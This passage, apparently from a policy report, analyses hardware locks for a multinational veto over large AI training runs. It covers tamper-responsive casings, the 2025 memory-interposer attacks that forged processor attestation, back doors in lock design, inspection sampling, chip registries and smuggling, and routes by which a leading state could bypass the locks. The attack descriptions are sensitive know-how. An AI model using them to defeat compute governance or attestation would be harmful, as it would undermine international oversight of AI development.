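The times and failure rates are invented, but the comparison is relevant to Ansari's claim that editing thousands of chips one by one is economically implausible even for a state. The claim seems right if each chip has thousands of locks, but doubtful if each has only one. Petrie adds that the circuits on advanced chips are too small for the most common editing tools to resolve, though a state may well own better tools.

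Ansari objects that scattered locks lie exposed across the chip with no single barrier around them, and that 40,000 transistors per block looks too few once designers add protection against glitching and power measurement. The extra transistors alone would not rule out the design. If every block needed three times as many, 10,000 blocks would take up 1.5% of an H100 instead of 0.5%.

A design flaw shared by all the blocks is a greater danger, because once an attacker finds it, thousands of identical blocks protect no better than one. This is another reason to mix several types of block on each chip.

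FlexHEG's secure enclosure concentrates the defence in one place. This allows better sensors and a stronger barrier, but an attacker who gets through defeats the whole lock. A high failure rate may not deter a state from trying. If half of all attempts destroyed the chip, a state that attacked 200,000 chips would still end up with 100,000 unlocked ones.

The two approaches can be combined, and Petrie lists enclosures among the extra protections for the off-switch. An attacker would then have to get through the enclosure before attacking the blocks.

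### How a casing works

A typical tamper-responsive casing has a fine mesh of conductors in its walls. A sensor inside continually measures the mesh's electrical properties, which change if somebody drills or cuts through it. Other sensors detect lasers, radiation, and sudden changes in voltage or temperature. A battery keeps the sensors running when the chip has no outside power, so an attacker cannot disable them by unplugging the device.

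If the casing protects a secret, it can respond to tampering by erasing the secret. For a shared veto, the chip must also stop working. *Technical Options* describes several ways to disable the chip. Capacitors could release a damaging voltage into it, or the response could permanently change thousands of tiny switches inside it. The most experimental option is a small charge of a material that burns very hot.

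A gentler method, which needs no battery, uses the casing's electrical properties as a key to decrypt the chip's firmware. Anyone who damages the casing destroys the key. But the firmware is the same on every chip, so if one employee of the manufacturer leaked an unencrypted copy, the owner could use it on all of them.

AI chips are hard to enclose because they run hot. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, and the air or liquid that carries the heat away has to pass through the casing without giving an attacker a way in. Larger casings are easier to build, and one could surround a whole rack. But at the rate Meta recorded while training Llama 3, a rack of 72 chips would have about 14 interruptions a year. Technicians could deal with many of these from outside, but whenever they had to open the casing, they would gain the access it is meant to prevent. *Technical Options* suggests installing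 spare chips inside so that the casing can stay shut.

### What the attacks of 2025 showed

Researchers have recently tested a related protection against people with physical access. Cloud companies sell confidential computing, in which the processor encrypts a customer's data even while using it, to stop the cloud company itself from reading it. The protected area is called a trusted execution environment. The processor can sign a report for the customer about the software inside it, much like the remote attestation that a shared veto would rely on.

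In 2025 three attacks defeated this protection on Intel and AMD server processors. Each used an interposer, a small device that sits between the processor and its memory.

| Attack | Type of memory | What the interposer does | Equipment cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Records encrypted data | Up to $1,000 |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Makes different addresses lead to the same place in memory | About $50 |
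| TEE.fail | DDR5 (newer) | Records encrypted data | Under $1,000 |

The cost figures for the two DDR4 attacks come from Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment. KU Leuven, the Belgian university behind Battering RAM, says its device costs less than 50 euros. Some of the Battering RAM researchers had broken AMD's protection in 2024 with $10 of equipment, according to SecurityWeek.

All three attacks exploit a shortcut in how the processors encrypt memory. The same data at the same address always produce the same encrypted value, so an observer can learn which values stand for which data. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues used this to recover the key that an Intel processor uses to sign its reports. Intel's system had rated the machine as fully up to date. With the key, they could forge reports for software that had no protection. They also passed Nvidia's check for confidential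 computing by presenting a genuine report from a different computer.

Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built theirs for less, using second-hand parts, tweezers and a soldering iron. A government could easily afford either version, but the difference suggests that other estimates of how hard a physical attack would be may also be too high, simply because nobody has yet tried to do it cheaply.

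The results do not show that an AI chip's own lock would fail, because the interposers connect to memory modules that plug into the server and would not fit an AI chip, whose main memory is built into the same package. But Nvidia's system relies on the server's processor to attest to the whole arrangement, as SecurityWeek reports, so an owner who controls that processor's key can mislead anyone who depends on the result. Nvidia's Blackwell chips now also encrypt the links between chips, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), but this does not remove the weakness, because a customer still checks the arrangement partly through a report from the server's processor.

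The manufacturers never promised that their chips would resist such attacks. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's system, explains that the design assumes the company housing the machine will not attack the hardware. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives this as the reason the company plans no fix. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists several recent generations of Intel server processors as affected, and Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot fix the encryption on current ones with an update.

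An older Intel system for personal computers resisted this type of attack because its encryption changed every time the processor wrote to memory. *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that the system was discontinued, partly because it was slow, and describes waiting for a robust hardware fix as unrealistic. Designers of AI chips would face the same choice between speed and protection.

Some services have responded by accepting reports only from machines in data centres they trust. That makes sense for a customer worried about a stranger's computer, but it does not help the keyholders in a shared veto, because they have to guard against the data centre's operator.

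### What certification leaves open

Some devices are built to resist attacks by the person holding them. FIPS 140-3 is the current US government standard for devices that store and use cryptographic keys, and its highest level, level 4, covers casings that respond to tampering. In 2025, *Technical Options* counted four level 4 devices, sold by IBM and Private Machines. Nobody has publicly broken any of them, though researchers broke an older IBM device.

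A certificate does not show whether a casing would stop a state. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that the standard was not explicitly designed with states in mind. The paper calls for new specifications for a "secure weight module", a sealed device that would store a model's weights and run the model without ever releasing them. Certified devices hold fairly simple circuits, and the paper expects that enclosing a full AI chip would be substantially harder. The module also has an easier task than the lock in one way, because its owner wants it to protect the weights from thieves.

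*Technical Options* judges that states can probably defeat the best casings available today, but says the cost per device is hard to estimate. The keyholders would need that figure to know how much time they had. Gekker and colleagues point out that no commercial testing team can fully imitate a highly resourced state, so ordinary testing may not provide it. Governments could test the casings themselves, but a government that found a way in would have good reason to keep it secret.

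Gekker and colleagues cite an estimate that leading firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop protection against states. CNAS gave the same range in 2024 for its proposed security module, and Ansari quotes it for on-chip mechanisms in general, with another four years for the hardware to spread. These look like one estimate repeated, so their agreement adds little confidence. If firms began in December 2026, the protection would be ready between mid-2028 and the end of 2030, and widespread between 2032 and 2034.

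A tamper-evident casing could come sooner. *Technical Options* estimates that adapting existing seals, locks and cameras to AI data centres would take 2 to 10 person-years, and that operators could use the results within one to three years. States could start with tamper-evident casings and later add a way to disable chips that have been tampered with, but until then the arrangement would be closer to verification than to a veto.

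### The locks on nuclear weapons

Permissive action links, which are code locks built into nuclear weapons, show that governments have taken a similar problem seriously before. Around 1960 the United States kept nuclear weapons in Europe for use by allied forces, sometimes on allied aircraft with very few American guards. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered that weapons assigned to NATO have locks that only a code from the American side could open. These locks were part of the weapon, whereas the two keys on Britain's Thor missiles belonged to the launch equipment, where crews could experiment with them.

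The early versions were fairly simple combination locks. Later ones allow only a few wrong codes before the weapon disables itself. Designers also placed the lock deep inside the weapon, so that someone trying to bypass it would probably damage parts the weapon needs. Petrie's advice to put the lock's transistors beside essential ones follows the same principle.

The precedent suggests that a lock can resist whoever holds the weapon, but the United States had three advantages that foreign keyholders would lack. It designed and built the weapons, so the allies who held them did not know the details of the lock. It needed the lock only to delay a thief until American forces could recover or destroy the weapon, whereas nobody could easily recover chips from a great power's territory. It could also build and test the locks without its allies' agreement. Under a shared veto, the country that holds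 the chips may also have made them, and would expect a say in how the lock works.

Breaking one lock gains an attacker much less with AI chips than with nuclear weapons. A thief who defeats one permissive action link has a nuclear weapon, but a government that unlocks one AI chip has a tiny fraction of what it needs for a large training run.

### Back doors in the design

A state that helps to design the lock can weaken it in advance. *Technical Options* gives the example of a casing that a state has secretly made vulnerable to a particular laser attack. A maker might also include a secret signal that shuts down other countries' chips, or one that introduces small errors into their work, as the Stuxnet computer worm did to equipment in Iran's nuclear programme.

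Publishing the design lets every state look for such flaws, and projects such as OpenTitan already publish designs for security processors. Aarne and Petrie argue that secrecy would add little protection, because the most likely attackers are the member states, which would know the design anyway. But a published design can still contain a weakness that nobody notices. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, including one for generating random numbers. A flaw of that kind in Petrie's off-switch could make a block repeat its nonces and therefore accept old licences.

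They would therefore have rival states design some parts together, with each side justifying every choice to the others. This matters most for the casing, because engineers can mathematically prove some software and circuit designs correct but have no comparable method for a physical barrier.

FlexHEG is easier to inspect than Petrie's off-switch, because foreign engineers would have to examine only the guarantee processor and the casing. To check the off-switch's blocks, they would need to see the layout of the whole AI chip, which companies like Nvidia keep secret.

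States that cannot agree on one design could each supply their own. In Aarne and Petrie's version, two blocs make separate guarantee processors to the same specification. All data pass through both, and the device locks if their outputs differ. A back door in an American processor would then fail unless the Chinese processor had one that did the same thing. But either bloc could stop the chips by making its own processor malfunction.

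With three processors, the device could follow the majority, so one faulty or compromised processor could neither open the lock nor stop the chip. But majority rule can undermine the treaty's signature requirement. If the treaty requires signatures from the United States, China and the European Union, but the device follows any two of their three processors, the Americans and Europeans could build a shared back door into theirs and approve a run that China had refused. The hardware has to be at least as strict as the treaty, so if every state has a veto over training runs, all three processors must agree before the device permits one.

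The part that compares the processors' outputs also needs protection. Aarne and Petrie suggest several nested casings, each from a different bloc. An attacker who knew a secret way through one would still have to get through the next, though each extra layer makes cooling harder. They think duplication might raise the cost of the security hardware from 5% to 10% of the system's cost, which they do not consider prohibitive.

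Another proposal is for each bloc to build the casings for its rival's chips. China would have every reason to make strong casings for American chips, as would the United States for Chinese ones. The blocs would not make each other's guarantee processors, because a hidden flaw in the licence check could let one bloc restrict the other's chips.

### Catching altered chips

A trustworthy design is of little use if the factory makes a different chip. Aarne and Petrie propose that an international body, or the main member states, monitor production directly. Representatives of each bloc would work at the factory, and some machines could not make a different design without their permission. A separate organisation would test the chips, with batches assigned to testing sites at random. Sealed packaging would protect the parts in transit.

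Inspectors would also take a random sample of finished devices, perhaps 1 in 1,000. They would check that the casing disables the chip when somebody tampers with it, and compare the circuits in fine detail with the approved design. These tests can destroy the device, so a production run of a million would lose up to 1,000.

If an attacker has altered n devices and inspectors sample a share p of all devices, the chance that the sample includes at least one altered device is

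1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 1,000 altered devices and a sample of 1 in 1,000, the chance that the sample includes at least one altered device is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. Aarne and Petrie describe the formula in a footnote as the chance that the sample includes none, but that chance is 37%.

Inspectors may sample an altered device without recognising the alteration. Aarne and Petrie suggest that inspectors might save money by doing the most thorough imaging on only some of the sampled devices. The last column of the table gives the results if they image one in ten sampled devices this way and the alteration is visible only in those images.

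| Altered devices | At least one in the sample (1 in 1,000) | At least one imaged (1 in 10,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 10% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 63% |
| 100,000 | Almost certain | 99.995% |

Sampling therefore protects well against an attempt to unlock enough chips for a large training run, but hardly at all against a single chip altered to steal a model. Detecting small numbers of altered devices requires a much larger sample. For a 95% chance of including at least one of 100 altered devices, inspectors would have to sample about 3% of production, or 30,000 in every million.

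Giving each customer devices chosen at random from the whole output would make a small batch of altered devices less useful to the attacker. Suppose a million devices include 1,000 altered ones, and the country that arranged the alteration buys 300,000. It would receive about 300 of the altered devices, and the other 700 or so would go to customers abroad, who might discover what it had done.

Ansari considers the most serious threat from states to be a change that affects an entire production run. Any sample would then contain altered chips, so the sampling rate would hardly matter. To detect the change, inspectors would have to spot it among tens of billions of transistors, and the approved design they compared the chips with would have to be trustworthy.

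Aarne and Petrie believe that even an imperfect version of these checks would make the factory harder to attack than the finished devices. That seems plausible for a guarantee processor made under joint supervision. But the checks all require inspectors inside the factory, so they give no protection if the plant is closed to foreigners.

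## Getting locks into the world's chips and accounting for the rest

Every design so far protects a chip that already has a lock, but a shared veto also has to deal with unlocked compute, the AI chips that have no working lock. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. If a treaty put locks on 95% of them, about a million would remain unlocked, enough for ten clusters of 100,000 chips. If the chips matched the H100, each cluster could repeat a training run the size of Grok 4's in 146 days without anybody's signature.

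A million unlocked chips would matter a great deal if one government could gather them in a few buildings, but hardly at all if ten thousand universities and small firms each held a hundred.

Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals for international AI agreements. They found that the proposals focus mostly on preventing violations at monitored sites, and less on tracking new chips or finding undeclared ones. They expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first.

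### Chips already in use

A census could start from sales records. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.1 million to China, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies or to owners it could not identify. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip does not establish where it is, and Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers only 15% of the chips, though it includes only sites big enough to confirm from public sources.

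Governments could do better than a private research group because they can compel companies to answer. Each state would declare its chips when it joined, and the others would compare the declarations with manufacturers' shipping records. Undeclared chips would show up as a gap between the two.

Owners could retrofit some of the declared chips. A firmware update might add offline licensing to H100s, though Nvidia alone would still sign the firmware. Where a chip cannot be fitted with a lock, inspectors might measure its power use and network traffic from outside, but Koopmanschap and Barten leave open whether this works in every case. As a last resort, the owner could switch the chip off and inspectors could check that it stays off. This is reliable, but it burdens a state with many old chips more than one that has just bought new ones.

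### Smuggled chips and missing chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview for Georgetown University's research centre CSET, cites an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 of these chips into China in 2024 and 2025. If they ran at the H100's speed, that many chips working together could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about a month.

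The true number could be quite different. Indictments and press investigations have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, but these give only a minimum. Researchers have to model the smuggling that nobody has caught. Trade statistics provide another clue. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia over the same two years, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

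Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the US Senate on 3 December 2026 that he believed smuggling was happening (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, a large customer in Singapore, in June 2025 because, Huang said, it got the impression when inspecting Megaspeed's data centres that the company did not want it to look at some of the boxes (Mollman 2026). A host who can choose which boxes to open can defeat an inspection, so a treaty's inspectors would need the right to open all of them.

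Locks would make future smuggling less useful, but they would not affect chips already smuggled. Their owners would be reluctant to register them, since that could expose their suppliers to American prosecution. A treaty could offer an amnesty for any chip declared by a certain date, but Washington would then have to accept chips it had tried to keep out of China.

Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing. A registry would list rented chips under their owner's name, so it would also need to record who is renting them.

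A government that wanted a secret reserve could also report chips as stolen, scrapped or lost in transit. If owners worldwide reported 1% of their chips missing, that would be about 200,000 chips. A missing chip with a working lock stops running when its licence expires. For unlocked chips, a treaty could require owners to produce the remains of every scrapped chip. It could also count missing chips as still in use, which would reduce the amount of computing the owner's country was allowed to run.

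### Checking where the chips are

A registry lists each chip, its owner and its location, but it goes out of date unless somebody checks it. One method is a ping-based check, in which a trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a private key and sends it back, and the server times the exchange. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so if the exchange takes one millisecond, the chip is no more than 100 km away. The owner can make the chip seem farther by delaying the answer, but cannot make it seem closer. Servers in several cities can narrow down the chip's location.

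IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* concludes that software-only location verification would be feasible and fairly cheap. CSET compared five types of check, including video inspections and inventory software, and found that only pings and physical inspections were accurate, secure, verifiable and repeatable enough. According to Tavenner, CSET's researchers then simulated over 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings.

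Pings can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best, according to a CSET figure cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds* (2026). That is too coarse to distinguish neighbouring data centres, and the check does not reveal who is using the chip. It also relies on the chip's private key staying inside the chip. An owner who extracts the key could use it to answer pings from an ordinary computer near the server while the chip works elsewhere. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose recognising each chip by physical quirks of its hardware instead of a stored key. Their method recognised up to 100% of chips in small-scale tests.

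Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips to American auditors. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require companies outside the United States that rent out AI chips to use the tool, but gave no start date. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, or about 0.5% of Epoch AI's count if all of them are frontier chips. Voltgrid News reports that the tool relies on signed reports that work only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, not on the H100.

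Location checks are good at detecting when a registered chip has moved. If a chip never responds, it could be broken, in storage or running in a hidden data centre, and someone has to go and look for it.

### Finding hidden data centres

Larger hidden sites are easier to find. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts (MW) of electricity, nearly all of which turns into heat. It needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers beside a building of only about 2,000 square metres. This looks odd from above, because in the United States only 3% of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones.

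A site with 1,000 chips can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or hotel. A site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. Electricity records become less useful too, because millions of medium-sized businesses each draw around 0.1 MW.

Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellite detection reliable above about 10 MW. They base this figure on a single test, in which a program found all the data centres above 10 MW and missed all four below it. They acknowledge that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller ones.

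The treaty's limit determines whether an undetected site matters. The table uses the earlier assumption that each H100 performs 3.42 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day. Its three run sizes are the strictest limit among the eight proposals and the sizes of the GPT-4 and Grok 4 training runs.

| Hidden H100s | Power | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 2 × 10²⁵ | Time to reach 5 × 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 7 hours | 6 days | 146 days |
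| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 days | 58 days | 4 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 29 days | 1.6 years | 40 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 292 days | 16 years | 400 years |

A treaty that restricts only the very largest runs can work even if a fair number of chips stay hidden. A site just small enough to avoid detection by satellite would need four years for a run of Grok 4's size, and the result would probably be out of date by then. But if the limit is 10²⁴ FLOP, a single container can reach it in under ten months. Each time better training methods forced the keyholders to lower the limit, they would have to find smaller sites. Faster chips also make the search harder, because the same computation fits in a smaller building.

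These figures also assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten say they cannot rule out a state concealing even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think the upper end would be difficult to hide. Whistleblowers would then matter more than satellites, because a site of that size needs so many staff and suppliers that one of them might talk.

### Consumer hardware and new production

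Koopmanschap and Barten leave gaming cards and other consumer chips out of their analysis, but warn that such hardware becomes easier to use as training methods require less communication between chips. A treaty could cover a warehouse with thousands of gaming cards like any other data centre, since it needs similar power and cooling. Cards spread over thousands of homes would be much harder to find, but they would have to exchange data over ordinary internet connections. Registering every card would extend an arms control treaty to private households, and few governments would attempt it while specialised chips remain much better for large runs.

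New AI chips are easier to control than old ones because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Three companies make that memory, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory through testing and packaging to a registered data centre. Any plant that refused inspectors would have to stop production. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory could not make frontier chips today, though a state might later build its own plants to escape the scheme.

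A census based on TSMC's and Nvidia's records would miss the chips China makes for itself, of which Huawei's are the best known. The advocacy group FDD Action (2026) quotes the former US official Chris McGuire, who says the best American chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's best and expects the gap to reach seventeen times by 2027. The group was campaigning for tighter export controls, which the comparison supports. If the comparison is right, China would need about five Huawei chips to replace one American chip, and could build up an unlocked stock only slowly.

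TSMC's records have gaps too. CSIS describes an allegation that Huawei obtained over two million chips from TSMC through front companies. A registry would therefore have to establish who really owns a chip's buyer. It would also need inspectors in Chinese factories, which Beijing is unlikely to allow unless foreign inspectors can also enter American chip plants and data centres.

### Gathering the chips instead of locking them

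States can control large training runs without waiting for new chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that relies on inspectors. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of superintelligence, published it in November 2025. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that finds existing AI chips and gathers them in monitored sites. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside those sites.

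The draft prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Sixteen H100s would take about 18 days to reach the lower threshold and five years to reach the upper one, so a small unmonitored cluster could not do much harm alone. GPT-4's training used 20 times the upper threshold. Existing models could stay in use.

At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips and would check whether the chips were training new models or only running existing ones. The coalition would develop tamper-resistant checks for the chips themselves so that inspectors could interfere less. Gathering the chips also lets someone cut the power to a whole site from one point, which Koopmanschap and Barten treat as the fallback when other checks leave doubts.

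The draft would also restrict research into better training methods, which chip locks cannot restrict. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, so governments could monitor it through interviews and whistleblowers.

However, this is verification, not a shared veto, because the host government controls the site, the power switch and the inspectors' visas. Scher and colleagues rely on sanctions against open violations and, if necessary, stronger action to disrupt the work.

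Monitoring sites could still make locks easier to introduce later. If the chips were already in known buildings, engineers could install network cards or casings there as the hardware became available, and fewer chips would be left to find. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist, and propose introducing the agreement in stages.

### The Chip Security Act

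The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, is the closest American lawmakers have come to requiring part of this machinery. It would direct the US Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the bills needed, and that Congress expected to release the text within days. The act is not yet law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

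The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 gives the department up to a year to impose the requirement, and periodic audits at the buyer's site would satisfy it. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that an owner who can predict an audit can move chips before the auditors arrive, and that a year is too long when AI is advancing so quickly.

The industry's trade association publicly doubts that tracking the chips is feasible, but Nvidia's representatives privately told Representative Bill Foster that it is. According to Newsroom America, the representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request for confirmation.

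Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* raises another objection, that a chip's location means little without context. A server in Singapore might be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. Others fear surveillance, but the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, replies that the companies would keep the location data and notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

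For a shared veto, the bill's main limitation is that it covers only exports. A registry based on it would include American chips in Malaysia but not those in Texas, where the United States could train its own frontier models. Foster intends to go further in 2027 with a bill that would require a licence to operate an advanced AI chip. A chip would need this licence before it could connect. That would be much closer to the operating licences described earlier, but the American government would presumably be the only keyholder.

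### Back doors and sovereignty

China has already objected to the idea of an American off-switch. In the summer of 2025 its internet regulator questioned Nvidia about "serious security issues" with the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. The regulator said American experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could be tracked and shut down remotely, according to a report quoted in Schneier (2025), *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*.

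Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025) reports that Nvidia replied that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". Nvidia argued that such features would give hackers a way in, and that no secret back door is good. Publishing the design of a shared veto's lock would address the objection to secrecy, but not the one about hackers.

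The sovereignty objection is that a state that accepts foreign locks on its chips lets other governments stop computers on its own territory. This objection is weaker against shared keys than against control by Washington alone, which would expose only China to shutdowns and give it no say over American training runs. Under the split rule described earlier, only the largest runs need every signature, so each state could block the other's largest runs but not its everyday computing.

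No government or leading AI company appears to have endorsed foreign-held keys, even in the 2026 proposals to pace AI development. Sharing the keys would address the one-sidedness in China's complaint. But no foreign government can currently stop an American data centre, and the United States would have to accept the kind of switch that Beijing objected to in 2025.

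## Whether a leader with superior AI could bypass or replace the locks

If the United States accepted foreign keys, it would be bound by them but would also have the best AI for getting around them. It could use that AI to find a flaw in the locks, design chips without them, or train strong models with less computing power. The veto can survive such attempts as long as the other governments act faster than the United States.

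### The timing condition

Let D be the time the other governments take to notice a bypass, R the time they then need to stop it, and B the time the leader needs to get from its first step to a finished model. The veto has force while

D + R < B

Responding after the model has been trained achieves little. In *The Closing Window* (2026), MIRI researcher Barnett points out that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but the finished model runs on a few. The weights of the largest open models fill about a terabyte, which is easy to copy, and nobody knows how to prove that a state has deleted every copy.

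The leader has seven main routes.

| Route | Time to take effect | What others could see | Main defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw in shared firmware | Hours, once found | Perhaps unusual power use | Proofs, several kinds of lock |
| Forged signatures | Hours, once possible | Licences that nobody issued | Newer algorithms, several on each chip |
| Opening chips by hand | Months | Damaged casings, chips switched off | Frequent inspections |
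| Making chips without locks | Months in an existing plant, years in a new supply chain | Factories, orders for machines | Dividing the supply chain among states |
| Better training methods | Gradual | Very little | Lower limits, restrictions on research |
| Theft from keyholders, or pressure on them | Possibly days | Nothing, or a surprising signature | Offline keys, more signatures |
| Open defiance | Depends on the method | Everything | Sanctions or force |

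### Slow tampering and a sudden flaw

Two invented cases show how much B can vary. In the first, a state opens the locks by hand at a rate of 500 chips a day, so a cluster of 100,000 takes 200 days. After two days it has altered 1% of them. The chance that an inspector who checks 100 random chips finds at least one altered chip is then

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

After a week the state has altered 3.5% of the chips, and the chance is 97%.

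These figures hold only if tampering always leaves marks and no chips are missing. If the state reports the first 1,000 altered chips as lost and moves them to another building, the inspectors will find nothing wrong with the rest. Aarne and Petrie suggest that devices keep a log of when they were switched off, so that the owner would have to explain every gap.

The state could start training before it has opened every chip. If each chip joined the training run as soon as it was unlocked, 100,000 H100s would complete a run of Grok 4's size on day 246. Nvidia's newer Rubin chips, training at 8-bit precision, would complete it on day 58, when the state had opened fewer than 29,000 of them.

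In the second case, the state finds a flaw in firmware that all the chips share. It can then unlock the whole cluster within hours, without leaving a mark on any chip. If the flaw also lets the owner falsify the chips' signed reports, remote checks will show nothing unusual.

| How the state unlocks 100,000 chips | Finished model on H100s | Finished model on Rubin chips, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|
| By hand, 500 a day | 246 days | 58 days |
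| Through a shared firmware flaw | 146 days | 8 days |

If the other governments notice after a week and need 90 days to respond effectively, the veto holds in both cases on H100s and fails in both on Rubin chips. They would probably take longer than a week to notice use of the firmware flaw. Faster chips weaken the veto even if their locks are no easier to open, because the forbidden run takes less time.

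### Flaws found by AI

*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model could find and exploit vulnerabilities by itself in almost every piece of software that researchers pointed it at, including several major cryptographic libraries. Under the disclosure programme it describes, the maintainers of open-source software hear about a flaw privately and have time to fix it before the details become public. But a government that found a flaw in the locks would keep it secret until it was ready to use it.

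Bug-hunting favours whoever has the better AI, which here is the state the locks are meant to restrain. Mathematical proof could offset that advantage, because even the best AI cannot find a bug that a correct proof has ruled out. In formal verification, somebody writes a proof about a program, and a small checking program checks every step. The other governments could run the checker themselves, so they would not have to trust the AI that wrote the proof.

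Such proofs used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude has written them for 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. The proofs concern security and cover the compiled code that the machine runs. The work also found bugs that people had overlooked for years. A lock should be easier to verify than most software because it can be small. Aarne and Petrie consider the guarantee processor's firmware and circuit design particularly suitable for formal verification.

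But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) lists their limits. The proofs apply only to 239 points where test programs feed data into the libraries, to inputs under 64 megabytes, and to a mathematical model of one type of processor running Linux. They show that a program will finish without crashing, misusing memory or failing one of its built-in checks.

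A licence check could meet that standard and still let a forbidden run start. For example, it could count three copies of the American signature as three signatures without crashing. A proof rules out this mistake only if the specification requires the signatures to come from different keyholders. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026), of the verification company Runtime Verification, argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the right specification and assumptions. They think verification left entirely to AI is very effective at finding bugs but does not yet establish that the code is correct.

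A proof about firmware also assumes that the circuit underneath behaves as modeled, and an attacker can violate that assumption with a laser or an ion beam. However, the attacker would have to do this one chip at a time. In the H100 example, proofs that ruled out a shared flaw would give the other governments 100 more days.

This protection is not ready yet. Gekker and colleagues rank tamper-proof hardware for model weights eighth among the most important tasks in AI security, and formally verified security mechanisms ninth.

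Defenders who find a flaw first still have to repair it. Under a unanimity rule, every keyholder must sign the repaired firmware, including any state that is secretly exploiting the flaw. A treaty could require fewer signatures for repairs than for new rules. But then someone would have to decide what counts as a repair, and a change that weakens the lock could look like a repair.

### Forged signatures

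A state that could forge foreign signatures could bypass the lock without finding a flaw in it, because the chips would accept any licence the state wrote. Until recently, such forgery seemed a distant danger that depended on quantum computers. In 2026, AI began to find weaknesses in the mathematics of cryptography as well as in the software that uses it.

The first prominent case was HAWK, a signature scheme that its designers intended to resist quantum computers and that NIST was evaluating. Birch (2026), in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*, recounts that experts had studied the scheme for two years when Claude Mythos Preview, working largely alone for about 60 hours, found a hidden symmetry that roughly halves HAWK's effective key strength. For the smallest test version, the work of recovering a private key fell from about 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. The designers withdrew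 the scheme. The researchers also found a better attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher. Neither result affected any system in use.

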